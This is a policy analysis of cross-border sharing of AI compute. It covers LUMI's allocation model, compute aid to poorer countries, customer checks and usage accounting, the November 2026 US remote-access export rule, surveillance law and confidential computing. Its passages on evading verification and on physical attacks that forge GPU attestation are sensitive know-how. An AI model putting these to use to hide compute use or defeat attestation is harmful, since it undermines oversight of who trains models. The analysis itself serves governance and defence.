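LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, comes closer than any data embassy to routine shared use of AI hardware. It cost €202 million and belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU-backed body for high-performance computing. The EU paid half, according to Computer Weekly, and a group of countries including Finland, Norway, Poland and Switzerland paid the rest.

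Time on the machine follows the money. Half goes to EuroHPC, which awards it to projects by peer review, and the partner countries divide the other half in proportion to what they paid, as set out in LUMI's *Resource allocation*. So, for each partner:

share of the machine = ½ × the country's contribution ÷ all partner countries' contributions

Norway is paying €20.4 million of the roughly €306 million that partner countries are contributing to LUMI-AI, the planned successor to LUMI, according to *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), an announcement by Sigma2, which runs Norway's national supercomputers. The partner countries' contribution is half of the total budget. The formula gives Norway 3.3% of the machine, and Sigma2 gives the share as just over 3%. That share will provide more computing power and storage than the whole of Olivia, Norway's most powerful supercomputer.

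Each country decides who may use its share. A Norwegian researcher can apply in Norway, under Norwegian policies, and can also compete for time from EuroHPC's half. But no partner has its own hardware. All jobs run on the same system under the same scheduling rules, and a national share is in effect a balance of chip-hours and storage. The University of Tartu in Estonia operates Puhuri, the service that handles allocation and billing, so the host does not keep the accounts alone. A wary receiving state might want the same arrangement.

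LUMI therefore resembles the science agency from the earlier example and counts as a cloud service, even though the partners helped to pay for the hardware. Finland, the host, has a 23% share, according to LUMI. Some computing time can go to urgent work outside the normal process, for instance in a pandemic or for national or EU security. Any shared machine probably needs a rule like this, but it also gives the operator a reason to put other work ahead of a partner's in a crisis. The World Economic Forum suggests time-bound protections so that surges in the host's demand do not displace foreign users.

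The conditions that make LUMI work may be hard to copy. Its partners are mostly wealthy European countries that already share many laws and institutions, they paid in advance, and much of the work is academic research. In Finland, joint projects between universities and companies can use the machine free of charge if an academic leads them and most of the results become public. Such users have less need to hide their work from the operator than a health ministry or defence agency would. Researchers outside Europe can take part only through a project whose lead investigator is based in the EU or an associated country.

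Sigma2's managing director, Hildegunn Vada, calls Norway's stake "digital sovereignty in practice", because the machine sits in Europe and follows European rules. This regional idea of sovereignty suits a country that is content to live under those rules. Countries also have to buy access again with each generation of hardware. LUMI-AI should have ten times LUMI's AI capacity when it starts operating in the second half of 2027, but only six countries are paying for it, and Belgium, which helped to fund LUMI, is not one of them.

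### Compute for countries that cannot pay

A country that cannot buy a share has to seek grants or subsidies, which usually come as cloud services. In September 2024 the US State Department and eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, announced the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which included computing credits for developing countries. A credit is a prepaid allowance with one provider. The provider owns the machines and admits users on its own terms, and the recipient's access ends when the allowance runs out. Credits deliver computing power only when someone uses them, so the sum announced is a poor measure of the help received.

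Pledges would be easier to judge if they were stated in GPU hours (a GPU is the most common type of AI chip), and at least one advocate has started to use that unit. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the technology executive Shikoh Gitau estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year, growing to 7.5 million over the next three years. She said that the continent had access to about 5% of what it needs. Digital Watch's report of the session, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), gives her figures.

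About 285 chips running day and night would supply 2.5 million hours in a year. Lake Mariner could supply them in a day and a half if they are H100 hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, they would cost $7.5 million, well under half of Norway's payment for LUMI-AI. The estimate probably covers only the demand that Gitau could document, and people would presumably find many more uses if compute were cheap. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, a donor could meet the present need without giving up a noticeable amount of compute.

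In February, Gitau was negotiating with "UNDP Italy" for 1.5 million GPU hours, which would cover 60% of one year's need. She presumably meant the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) set up with the Italian government. None of the hours had been pledged or delivered at that point.

The summit's working group on access to AI resources, which India chaired with Kenya and Egypt, proposed a platform called MAITRI for sharing compute, data and models. It would be voluntary and non-binding, so a country could join without contributing any chips. India's AI programme is much more concrete and aims to deploy more than 38,000 GPUs as public infrastructure, but it builds capacity at home instead of relying on remote access.

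Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, doubted at the same session that it would be practical for distant countries such as India and Indonesia to share machines. He cited delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds and laws that require data to stay in the country. The legal obstacle is real, but the delay seems a weak objection. It would hurt a training run split between two countries, and perhaps some live services. But a ministry that trains its model in one place has to send the data only once, and few people waiting for a chatbot's answer would notice a tenth of a second. Seow also suggested that users pool their demand to negotiate better prices from cloud providers, with subsidies for organisations that work in the public interest. This would suit countries whose separate needs are too small to interest a large provider.

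Cheap computing time does little for people who cannot use it. Martin Tisné, who was France's envoy for public-interest AI, warned the session about "white elephant" data centres that are underused because local data, suitable models or skills are lacking. Remote access avoids the need for a local data centre, but a university with nobody to prepare its data can waste a cloud grant just as thoroughly, and the waste is harder to see.

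Several larger schemes are still proposals. One, a Global Alliance for Computational Power, was the subject of a workshop in the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025). The workshop looked for lessons from GAVI, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries. GAVI is a useful model for pooling money and bargaining with suppliers, but less useful for oversight, because donors know what a vaccine will do, whereas compute can be used to train a model they would not have agreed to support.

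T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries (LMICs)* (2025), a think-tank paper for the G20 group of large economies, suggests that the G20 set standards for valuing contributions in kind, including computing power. A provider that gives away a million idle chip-hours can report their full list price as a donation, though they may have cost it little more than the electricity. A common standard would at least let recipients compare offers.

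In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) call on the G7 group of rich democracies to go beyond donations and establish enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to AI technology, including compute. These guarantees would be hard to enforce, since a poor country has few ways to penalise a G7 government that breaks its promise.

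## How can the sending state know who is using the compute, and how much?

A state that shares compute can enforce conditions on its use only if it knows who is using it. Banks have long had a similar problem, because people who launder money rarely open accounts in their own names. Governments therefore require banks to establish who their customers are and who owns or controls them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes that the United States require cloud companies to do the same.

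Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in American export controls, which kept Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. They also thought a government could control rental more precisely than sales, since a provider can suspend access at any time. Their scheme would apply only above a compute threshold, which the government would set high enough to spare ordinary customers and adjust as AI changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. A year later, Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers also verify what customers do and enforce the rules.

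### What a provider can find out

Suppose a company in Nairobi asks a provider in the sending state for 500 chips. The provider collects its registration papers, address and payment details and compares them with public registers. It then traces the company's owners, since the Nairobi company may belong to one in Dubai that belongs to one in Shenzhen, and checks every name it finds against sanctions lists. It also asks what the chips are for, and seeks an explanation if the request doesn't fit the business, as when a chain of dental clinics wants 500 chips. The provider keeps the papers and repeats the check if the company changes owner or its use suddenly jumps.

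Few customers want hundreds of AI chips at once, so a provider has far fewer customers to check than a bank with millions. At $3 per chip-hour, 500 chips cost about $13 million a year, so the provider can afford to spend several days checking each customer of that size.

Ownership is probably the hardest thing to check. Many countries do not make companies publish their owners, and one company can control another by contract without owning any of it. Even a perfect check identifies only the company that signs the contract. That company can still lend its password to someone else or use its own account to do someone else's work.

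Measuring use is easier, because a provider's bills already show how many chip-hours each account used. From these the provider can calculate the most computation a customer could have done, without looking at the work itself. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the Nairobi company uses 500 of them for 30 days, the ceiling is:

500 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

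Real jobs might reach 40% of that maximum. The maximum doubles if the customer computes with 8-bit numbers, and a provider that rents out whole machines may not know whether the customer is using them.

A government that wants reports only on large customers can define "large" by the rate of computation, in TPP, or by total FLOP. A provider can check the rate before it signs the contract, but the rate doesn't reflect how long the customer will use the chips. A customer with 700 chips for three years does far more computing than one with 2,000 chips for a month, yet a reporting threshold of 1,000 chips would cover only the second. A limit on total FLOP avoids this problem and corresponds better to the size of a training run. However, someone has to add up the use over many months, and a customer that crosses the limit has already done the computing.

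Any fixed limit also gets out of date. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. If so, a limit that excludes dangerous models today will let some through in a few years. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. A customer could then rent a modest amount from each of several providers without any of them noticing. A government office that received reports from all the providers might notice, which is a good reason to send reports there instead of leaving each company to watch its own customers.

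### When the tenant is another state's institution

A cloud provider has a separate account for each customer, but an intermediary controlled by the receiving state looks from outside like one very large tenant. The sending state knows who the tenant is because it signed an agreement with the tenant's government. The intermediary itself checks the hundreds of people who log in, so the sending state has to rely on the intermediary's records to know who they are.

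The sending state can at least check whether the records account for all the chips' time. A facility with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the intermediary's register shows 600,000 hours of use and 70,000 hours when chips were idle or under repair. At 40% of full speed, the missing 50,000 hours amount to about 7 × 10²² FLOP, enough to do the health ministry's training run 17 times. Busy chips draw much more power than idle ones, so auditors can get a rough idea from the electricity meter of whether someone used those hours.

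This kind of accounting can reveal unrecorded use, because secret users would still consume chip-hours that the register doesn't account for. But the accounts would balance if the intermediary entered those users' work under a real university's name. To find such misuse, auditors would have to pick names from the register and ask the people to show what they had made. A front company would struggle to discuss a cancer model for an hour, as a real researcher could. A defence ministry would refuse such an interview, and many other institutions would resent it.

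The two states could limit how much auditors see. Each night the intermediary could give the sending state a cryptographic commitment to that day's register, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the entries but would no longer match if someone changed them. Auditors could later choose a few days at random and see the names for those days only. The intermediary couldn't change its records undetected after learning which days they had chosen, although it could still have written false entries in the first place.

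Knowing who is using the compute depends heavily on the data centre's staff, because an administrator can create an account that appears in no register, or sell a password. Harack and colleagues count verifiable controls on personnel among the basic components of verification. In a data centre, these might include a rule that two people approve every new account, physical login keys assigned to one person each, and a log that administrators can add to but not edit. The sending state could ask to keep a copy of the log. Cloud providers need similar precautions, but the sending state can also inspect a domestic company, fine it or prosecute its employees. It might not be able to do the same with foreign officials.

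An agreement would also ban resale, and the ban needs a careful definition. A university could train a model on its share of the machines and then sell a foreign company the right to query the model. The company would benefit from the compute even though the university had not resold any chip-hours. Users have the most reason to resell when the compute is a gift, because they can sell each free chip-hour for about $3, whereas a user who pays the market price gains nothing by reselling at that price. Donors should therefore expect to spend more on checking than sellers do, although the recipients of gifts are the least able to handle the paperwork.

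Some risk of misuse will remain even with good records and honest auditors. Harack and colleagues rate transfers of AI resources between states as verifiable, but only if the sending state considers that risk tolerable. They do not expect five years of serious technical work to remove this condition.

### Chinese companies as tenants

The largest test of customer checks so far involves customers that the United States would prefer to exclude. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Jakarta, through an Indonesian telecoms company that had bought them. INF Tech does not seem to have hidden its identity. A customer check would have identified it as a Chinese company but would probably not have stopped the deal, because the rules at the time did not clearly forbid it.

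A rule from October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, it did not expressly mention chips that stay in a third country while a Chinese company uses them over the internet. Demand moved to China's neighbours, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

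By November 2026, remote access made up roughly a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. It puts the latter at 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate of 2.8 million for all of China's compute, and ChinaTalk calls the new numbers illustrative. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the foreign capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants.

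In early November the American company Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, after US officials expressed concern. Tencent's identity was clear without a customer check, but checks matter more when an intermediary stands between the chips and their real user. ChinaTalk cites Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation in the United States. It argues that compute already reaches Chinese firms through companies that look innocuous, so a new rule may be evaded in the same way.

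Nvidia has introduced checks of its own. In November it told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported in December that Nvidia will also require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its chips are. The software should help against smuggling but not against remote use, because a chip in Johor stays in Johor when someone in Shenzhen logs in to it.

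### The American rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department now regulates such rentals directly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre if it knows that the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China.

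An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule also counts access across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The definition does not seem to cover a customer who rents from several unconnected companies.

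A Chinese group also cannot avoid the limit by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule is based on the customer's ultimate parent. A supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that including control makes this broader than an ownership test.

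The rule also covers customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it can apply when an unrestricted customer trains models for a company from a listed country, takes part in the training or merely provides it with models. Data centres may have to rewrite their contracts to get this information, and so may their customers. The foreign company that queried the university's model in the earlier example would count as a beneficiary under the rule if it came from a listed country and the amounts were large enough.

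Suppliers gain nothing by not asking who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. This is a sensible way to deal with missing information, and it would hurt an intermediary that kept its users secret. Suppose that Kenya ran an institution in a Norwegian data centre and refused, on grounds of sovereignty, to say who used it. Although Kenya is not the rule's target, a supplier of American chips would have to treat the refusal as a warning sign.

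The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data centre starts to supply listed companies above the limit, the change of use counts as a transfer and needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Whoever holds the chips must obtain the licence, including operators who had no part in importing them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for American companies' sites abroad. Data centres that already supply listed companies with a "significant volume" of compute have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule does not define "significant volume", but WilmerHale thinks it probably means the same 12 million TPP.

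A data centre needs no licence for compute that a customer uses only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as someone reports the arrangement. The same chips can train a language model, and no check on the customer can establish how they are used, so this exception works only if the government can tell one computation from another. The exception could be large. The company that runs the two biggest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

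The rule separately requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. In these five countries, buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports each month who received which chips and how many. The rule sets different terms for the United Arab Emirates.

ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, because a week after its release President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as chief executive amid a scandal over chip diversion and espionage. It estimates that every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by just over a month by the end of 2028.

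### How much is 12 million TPP?

An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,830. The limit therefore corresponds to 12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips. At 40% of full speed, in a year of 31.5 million seconds, these chips perform:

758 × (9.895 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Compute available at the limit | Amount |
|---|---|
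| H100 chips | 758 |
| Chip-hours in a year | 6.6 million |
| Cost of a year's rent at $3 per chip-hour | About $20 million |
| FLOP in a year | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Time needed for the health ministry's training run | About four hours |

The yearly total is just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A customer exactly at the American limit would need about a year and three weeks to reach the European one, or roughly half that if it trained with 8-bit numbers. The match may well be a coincidence, since one limit applies to a rate and the other to a total. Still, a customer could train a model above the European threshold without a licence if it was willing to wait about a year, though the model would by then be well behind the best.

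The limit is low by commercial standards. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and the new rule formally repeals, set its licence exemption for small orders at more than twice this limit, according to WilmerHale. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would amount to three times the limit even if each were only as powerful as an H100. On the same assumption, Tencent's cancelled lease would amount to 130 times the limit.

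### Poor countries on the restricted list

The limit looks much more generous for a poor country. The health ministry's 64 chips come to about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of what the rule allows. The 2.5 million chip-hours a year that Shikoh Gitau estimated for the whole of Africa would use well under half of the yearly amount in the table.

The restricted group has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). It has long included some of the world's poorest countries, such as Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. Washington restricts arms sales to these countries mostly because of wars and internal violence. The rule applies equally to Haiti and China, although Haiti is not suspected of building a frontier model.

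So in principle, a data centre could give a Haitian company several hundred chips without a licence. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator has to add together the compute it supplies to separate restricted customers. If it does, one large Chinese customer could use up the whole allowance, and even ten chips for a Haitian company would then need a licence. It is also unclear how the rule treats public bodies. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in some places to "companies", which would seem to exclude a health ministry, and in others to any "entity", which would include one.

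A greater danger is that providers will turn away everyone from the listed countries. Banks often do this with customers from places under sanctions, because the cost of checking a small account exceeds the profit on it. A cloud company that earns $30,000 a year from a university in Kinshasa has little reason to pay lawyers to decide whether the university counts. The Commerce Department could prevent much of this at almost no cost by announcing that public-interest users below some small limit, say 100 chips, need no checks beyond their identity. (Cuba, Iran and North Korea are also subject to much wider American sanctions, which such an announcement would not affect.)

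### Data centres inside the United States

The rule does not cover data centres on American soil. Its licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and American export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. A chip that goes to a data centre in Virginia and stays there involves none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the phrase "data centers, wherever located" in one passage, which could suggest broader coverage, but the summary of the rule refers to "overseas" data centres, and WilmerHale likewise describes a requirement for shipments to any foreign country. ChinaTalk also concludes that a Chinese firm could rent chips in Virginia, although it expects the government to clarify the point.

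The rule does not apply when the United States is the state sharing compute by remote access. But if Norway is the sending state and its data centre contains American chips, the Norwegian operator needs American permission before it can give a Sudanese company access to 1,000 H100s. To share compute without that permission, Norway would have to use chips outside American jurisdiction, and few of those are as good as Nvidia's.

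The United States may soon regulate its own data centres as well. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of any technology subject to American export rules, whether through the internet or a cloud service. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a version in the Senate, as MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount* reports. The bill had not become law by mid-November and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

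Part of the idea may survive in another bill, the AI Overwatch Act. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland. The act includes language against Chinese AI firms' remote use of advanced chips, but only in overseas data centres, so the gap in Virginia might remain. A third proposal, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, targets chips that foreign adversaries rent from American cloud companies. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) describes it as a way to help providers flag suspicious behaviour and report misuse.

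The best argument for the Remote Access Security Act is that it would give future controls a firmer legal basis. The Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It supported the Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers, but has now issued its rule without them. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the department has the authority for every part of the rule, and a data centre that loses a large customer has an obvious reason to challenge it in court. The department also maintains that the 2023 rule already barred some of these rentals, including those where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions about past deals contestable. The Act would also let the department treat a rental in Virginia like one in Johor, Malaysia.

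The case against the Act is mainly that it would leave too much to the department's discretion. It covers foreign persons in general, so a later administration could use it to restrict a Kenyan university or a French company as well as Tencent. Every foreign customer of an American cloud would face that risk, and some would move to providers elsewhere. The United States could also lose information. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, the American provider knows how many it uses and can switch them off the same day, which is the advantage that Egan and Heim saw in regulating rental. If the Act drove that company to a data centre in a country that shares nothing with Washington, the chips in Virginia would be free for someone else, but the American government would know less about what China can compute.

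A narrower law could keep most of the benefits. Congress could give the department power over remote access only above a stated amount of compute and only for listed countries, and exempt small public-interest users by name. The limit of 12 million TPP would be a reasonable starting point if someone revises it as chips and algorithms improve.

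## What security risks does each side take?

An American provider that can switch off a foreign tenant's chips the same day can usually also read the data on them, and other parties could too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could read users' questions, the answers and the model itself on an ordinary machine: the hypervisor, the host's operating system, another tenant, or someone with physical access.

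The obvious danger for the health ministry is that somebody copies its five million patient records or the model it trained on them. The ministry wouldn't notice, because copying leaves the original intact. A host could also alter results, for instance by changing the training data so that the model overlooks one dangerous combination of drugs. Altering results takes far more effort than copying, and a health ministry is an unlikely target. A foreign ministry that uses a model to analyse treaties is a more likely one.

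The third risk is that a provider secretly delivers less computing power than it sold. For example, it could promise 64 chips but deliver the work of 55, by slowing the chips when electricity is expensive or by running other customers' jobs on them at intervals. This seems the most likely of the three risks with a small provider under financial pressure, because it saves money and looks like an ordinary technical problem.

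### Legal access to a foreign user's data

If a host government can order the provider to hand over data, it does not need to break into any systems to get it. The two most relevant US laws are the CLOUD Act and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without an individual warrant. Grayer (2026) explains in *FISA* that the government can compel telephone and internet companies to give it access to traffic on the internet's main lines, and email providers "and others" to hand over messages. Nearly 350,000 people or entities are targeted a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). A target need not be suspected of a crime, so an agency could lawfully target a ministry official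 in Nairobi if it expects to learn something useful about foreign affairs. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that the Act lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Public accounts are less clear about how the law applies to a training run, which is hardly a communication in the usual sense.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but this gives foreign users little protection. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that a court order from March allows collection to continue until March 2027. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still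 wants Congress to renew the law soon, in case companies start refusing to cooperate.

In criminal investigations, the CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges companies under American jurisdiction to produce data that they possess or control, wherever they store it, if investigators have a warrant or other valid legal process. The Act changes little for records in a Virginia data centre, which an ordinary American warrant already covers, but it matters much more if an American company runs the ministry's machines in Norway. It also lets the American government sign agreements under which foreign police can request data directly from American companies. Providers have an express right to challenge some orders that conflict with the law of a country with such an agreement, but few countries have one.

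The CLOUD Act does not require a company to decrypt data it has no means of reading. Section 702 orders can demand technical assistance as well as data, so a provider is more exposed to them if it can weaken its own protections.

A receiver-controlled intermediary removes the easiest legal route for surveillance, because no American company has an account on its machines. American agencies could still monitor the ministry in other ways. A 2024 amendment extended Section 702 to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which might include the intermediary's landlord. The intermediary would also be part of a foreign government operating in the United States, and since 1978 the Act has allowed surveillance of such bodies with a special court's approval. A treaty like the one between Estonia and Luxembourg could forbid searches of the premises, but it would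 not stop a determined intelligence service.

Customers seem to take this risk into account. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent computing power in third countries instead of the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders.

### The sending state's risks

An intermediary brings engineers who work for a foreign government into a building full of advanced chips. They could study how the facility works or try to get into another tenant's machines, perhaps through the small management computer in each server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that this computer normally gives full access to everything in the server, which could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. The sending state can reduce this danger with a separate hall, background checks and escorts. A cloud service avoids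 it almost entirely because the customer never enters the building.

Cloud services carry a different risk, because they put foreign users on machines that domestic customers also use. Nertney and Mandakolathur concede that nobody can fully vet every potential user of a public cloud. AI chips are easier to separate than ordinary processors, since providers often assign a whole chip to one virtual machine at a time. But Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, warn that data left on a chip could reveal an earlier job or even its encryption keys to the next user, so the chip has to wipe its memory before reuse. Both sides face this risk, since an incomplete wipe could expose the ministry's records as easily as a domestic company's.

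The sending state may worry most that a tenant will use the compute against it. Tan points out that foreign customers rent the same chips that the Pentagon uses for work on automated targeting. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, but they have the technical ability to do so. The host of an intermediary lacks that ability unless the agreement provides for it.

| Risk | Who bears it | Cloud service | Receiver-controlled intermediary |
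|---|---|---|---|
| Host reads data or models | Receiving state | High without special hardware | Lower, but the host can still spy or force its way in |
| Host alters results | Receiving state | Possible through the provider's software | Lower, for the same reason |
| Slower machines than promised | Receiving state | Hard to see from outside | Low, since its own engineers see the hardware |
| Foreign staff near the hardware | Sending state | Almost none | High |
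| Leaks between tenants | Both | Present on shared machines | Low in a separate hall |
| Compute used against the host | Sending state | Provider can look at a job or stop it | Higher |

The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured these risks for an intermediary. Moving to an intermediary shifts most of the risk from the receiving state to the sending state, and no arrangement of staff and buildings makes both states safer on every row of the table. Tan also gives the intelligence that American agencies might gain from foreign users of American clouds as a reason to keep access open. Parts of the host government may therefore see the receiving state's main risk as a benefit.

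### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to protect users from the machine's operator without stationing anyone on site. It combines protections in the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, with protections in the AI chip. If the ministry rents Nvidia chips in this mode, the process runs roughly as follows, according to Gu and colleagues and to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

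1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each AI chip. Only a security processor inside the chip can use it, and nobody can change it later.
2. When the machine starts, the AI chip accepts only firmware that carries Nvidia's digital signature.
3. The main processor creates a confidential virtual machine for the ministry. It encrypts that machine's memory with a temporary key that the provider's hypervisor never holds.
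4. The virtual machine and the AI chip agree on a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them. Anyone who taps the connection sees only scrambled data.
5. Both processors produce signed reports on their identity, firmware and security settings. This is remote attestation. The ministry compares the reports with the manufacturers' reference values.
6. If everything matches, a server at the ministry releases the key to the patient records, in a form that only this virtual machine can open. Training can then begin.
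7. At the end, the chip wipes its memory and the temporary keys disappear.

The order of the steps matters most, because the ministry's key stays at home until the distant machine has proved what it is.

Encryption does not protect all the data. The H100 keeps data unencrypted in the chip's own memory, behind access controls, because Nvidia considered it highly impractical to open the chip package and probe inside. When eight H100-generation chips work together, the traffic between them is also unencrypted, though the newer Blackwell generation encrypts it. The conference presentation *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes that Nvidia's system secures bulk data but not always the context around it, such as the bookkeeping information attached to commands.

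A failed check does not prove tampering either. NVIDIA has warned customers that a routine repair, which disables a faulty memory channel, changes the chip's measurements and can make older driver software report a mismatch. The ministry would need someone who can tell such a repair from tampering, or it will either stop work needlessly or learn to ignore alarms.

The ministry also has to trust the manufacturers. Nvidia makes the key, signs the firmware and runs the service that checks the reports. Harack and colleagues observe that unless states can verify how a leading chip is made, they have to accept that it might contain a back door. If the United States is the host, the same government has authority over both the data centre and the manufacturer. Confidential computing therefore protects a ministry less against the US government than against a rogue employee at a Norwegian data centre.

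### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without the protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200s, a Blackwell chip. The protection reduced throughput by 1 to 3% for answering questions with a large model when they configured the software well, and by 10 to 13% for training on eight chips. With standard software, throughput fell by 30 to 40% on some jobs. Their employer, Confidential.ai, works in this field, so it has an interest in low figures, but they report the bad results along with the good ones.

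The calculations hardly slow down, but communication does. Each command to the AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer, and the links between chips lose roughly 10 to 18% of their capacity. Software that bundles hundreds of commands into one avoids most of the command delay. Training slows down more because its chips constantly exchange data.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, got less favourable results from a single H100 rented from Google. Without the protection, the chip produced 18% more text per second with a small model and 21% more with a larger one. With the protection, users waited 22% and 28% longer, respectively, for the first word of an answer. Wang and colleagues advise customers to reserve 15 to 25% extra capacity at first. This study is probably the better guide for a ministry that rents a standard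 product and has no specialist to tune it.

Even the higher figures are affordable. The ministry's training run takes about 2,900 chip-hours, or $8,700 at $3 an hour, so a quarter more would add about $2,200. The bigger difficulty is that Nvidia's system covers up to eight chips in one virtual machine, and the ministry wanted 64. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they consider structurally harder to protect with little overhead. The ministry could instead run the whole job on one eight-chip server. At H100 speed, that would take 15 days without the protection and about 17 with it, and few health ministries would need the result sooner.

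### Attacks by someone in the building

In the autumn of 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks that let people with physical access to a server defeat the protections in its main processor. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on machines with an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, worked on current Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reports that it also undermined attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the confidential virtual machine in the main processor. A host that can forge the attestation report could get the ministry to release its key to an unprotected machine.

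Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors as affected, along with the Xeon 6, the family in Asad and Grunseid's test server. Intel maintained that its promised protections did not cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the weakness their attack exploits. AMD did issue extra protections in December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access, although it considered that one out of scope too, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

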